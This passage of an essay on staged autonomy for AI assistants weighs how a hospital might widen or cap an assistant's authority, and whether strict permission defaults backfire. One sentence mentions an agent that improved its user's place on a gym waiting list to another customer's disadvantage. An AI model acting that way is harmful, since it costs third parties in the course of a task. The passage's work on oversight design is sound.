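If Mr B grants the same three fields every day, the hospital should probably add them to the assistant's normal scope. Staged autonomy generalizes this idea by widening an assistant's authority in steps as evidence of good performance builds up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it, along with a way to withdraw authority after failures.

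*The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes giving an agent a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent starts by only observing. To move up a level, it needs evidence of competence and a recorded decision by a person, but the system moves it down automatically if quality drops. A good record with knee MRI requests would therefore not give the hospital's assistant more autonomy in handling appeals against refusals.

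Accuracy alone is a poor test of whether an assistant should get more authority, since an accurate assistant can still waste its users' time. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), about agents that map disasters from satellite images, includes a stage in which the agent works on live events but nobody releases its results. The agent's users measure its agreement with human analysts, how often it abstains usefully, and how much staff time it saves, and they set the thresholds for moving to the next stage.

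A threshold strict enough to exclude unreliable assistants can also exclude reliable ones. Suppose the hospital wants an error rate below 1% and will stop requiring approval for routine requests after 300 in a row without an error. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass this test about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), which seems an acceptable risk. But an assistant with half that error rate would pass only about 22% of the time, so the hospital would usually keep requiring approval for an assistant that met its standard. The hospital should also count errors before Mr B corrects them, or the assistant will get credit for his work.

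No practical number of successes can show that a rare disaster won't happen. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) therefore argues for a fixed limit on an agent's authority that even a perfect record cannot raise. For the hospital, that limit could bar the agent from withdrawing requests and marking scans as urgent. The paper also argues that an agent that has changed should not automatically keep its old authority. That seems right when the change is a new language model, since some newer models did worse than their predecessors at citing pages that supported their claims.

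*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) supports standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks whose effects are easily reversed, but calls for permissions in health care to adapt to the risk. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) similarly supports letting a clinical system take part directly in operations only after convincing evidence that it behaves safely and stably. By these standards, the hospital could let the assistant save drafts freely long before letting it send them.

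### Who should bear the cost of strict defaults

One side of this dispute holds that strict defaults defeat themselves. A clerk who keeps hitting refusals may switch the protection off, choose "always allow", or paste Ms A's file into a public chatbot where the hospital has no filter, log or approval gate. Suppose a strict design prevents 90% of harmful exposures but only 60% of staff use it, while a looser one prevents 70% and 95% use it. If the rest have no protection, the strict design prevents 54% of exposures overall and the looser one about 67%. (These figures are invented.)

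Suppliers face a similar temptation. *Apples and Oranges* (2015) gives the example of software for translating web pages, which is easiest to build with full power over every page, although narrower designs exist. Developers who ignore least privilege can offer more with less effort, and users can hardly tell which software follows the principle. The paper warns that all software may end up with full privileges, which would make the permission system irrelevant.

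The other side points out that the people who choose a loose default often don't bear its risks. The hospital saves staff time, while Ms A's psychiatric history is exposed. Andrew's agent improved his place on the gym's waiting list to another customer's disadvantage. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature.

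The claim that strict defaults backfire is plausible, but there is little evidence for it in AI assistants. The user in *Options, Not Clicks* is a constructed example, and *Apples and Oranges* is mainly about developers' incentives. Yan's participants chose "allow" for only 7% of their standing rules, so they seldom loosened the controls. None of these sources measures how many clerks would turn to an unapproved tool.

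The stronger case is for strict limits wherever a patient, client or stranger would suffer the loss, with the organisation paying to make those limits workable. The hospital gains most from the automation, so it should pay for good templates, quick temporary permissions and enough reviewers, instead of leaving clerks to deal with the delays. Clerks could still loosen settings that affect only their own work, such as whether the assistant may reorganise their drafts. The hospital should also record how often staff switch protections off or do tasks by hand because the assistant could not do them. If clerks keep typing in physiotherapy dates themselves, the assistant's scope is probably too narrow.
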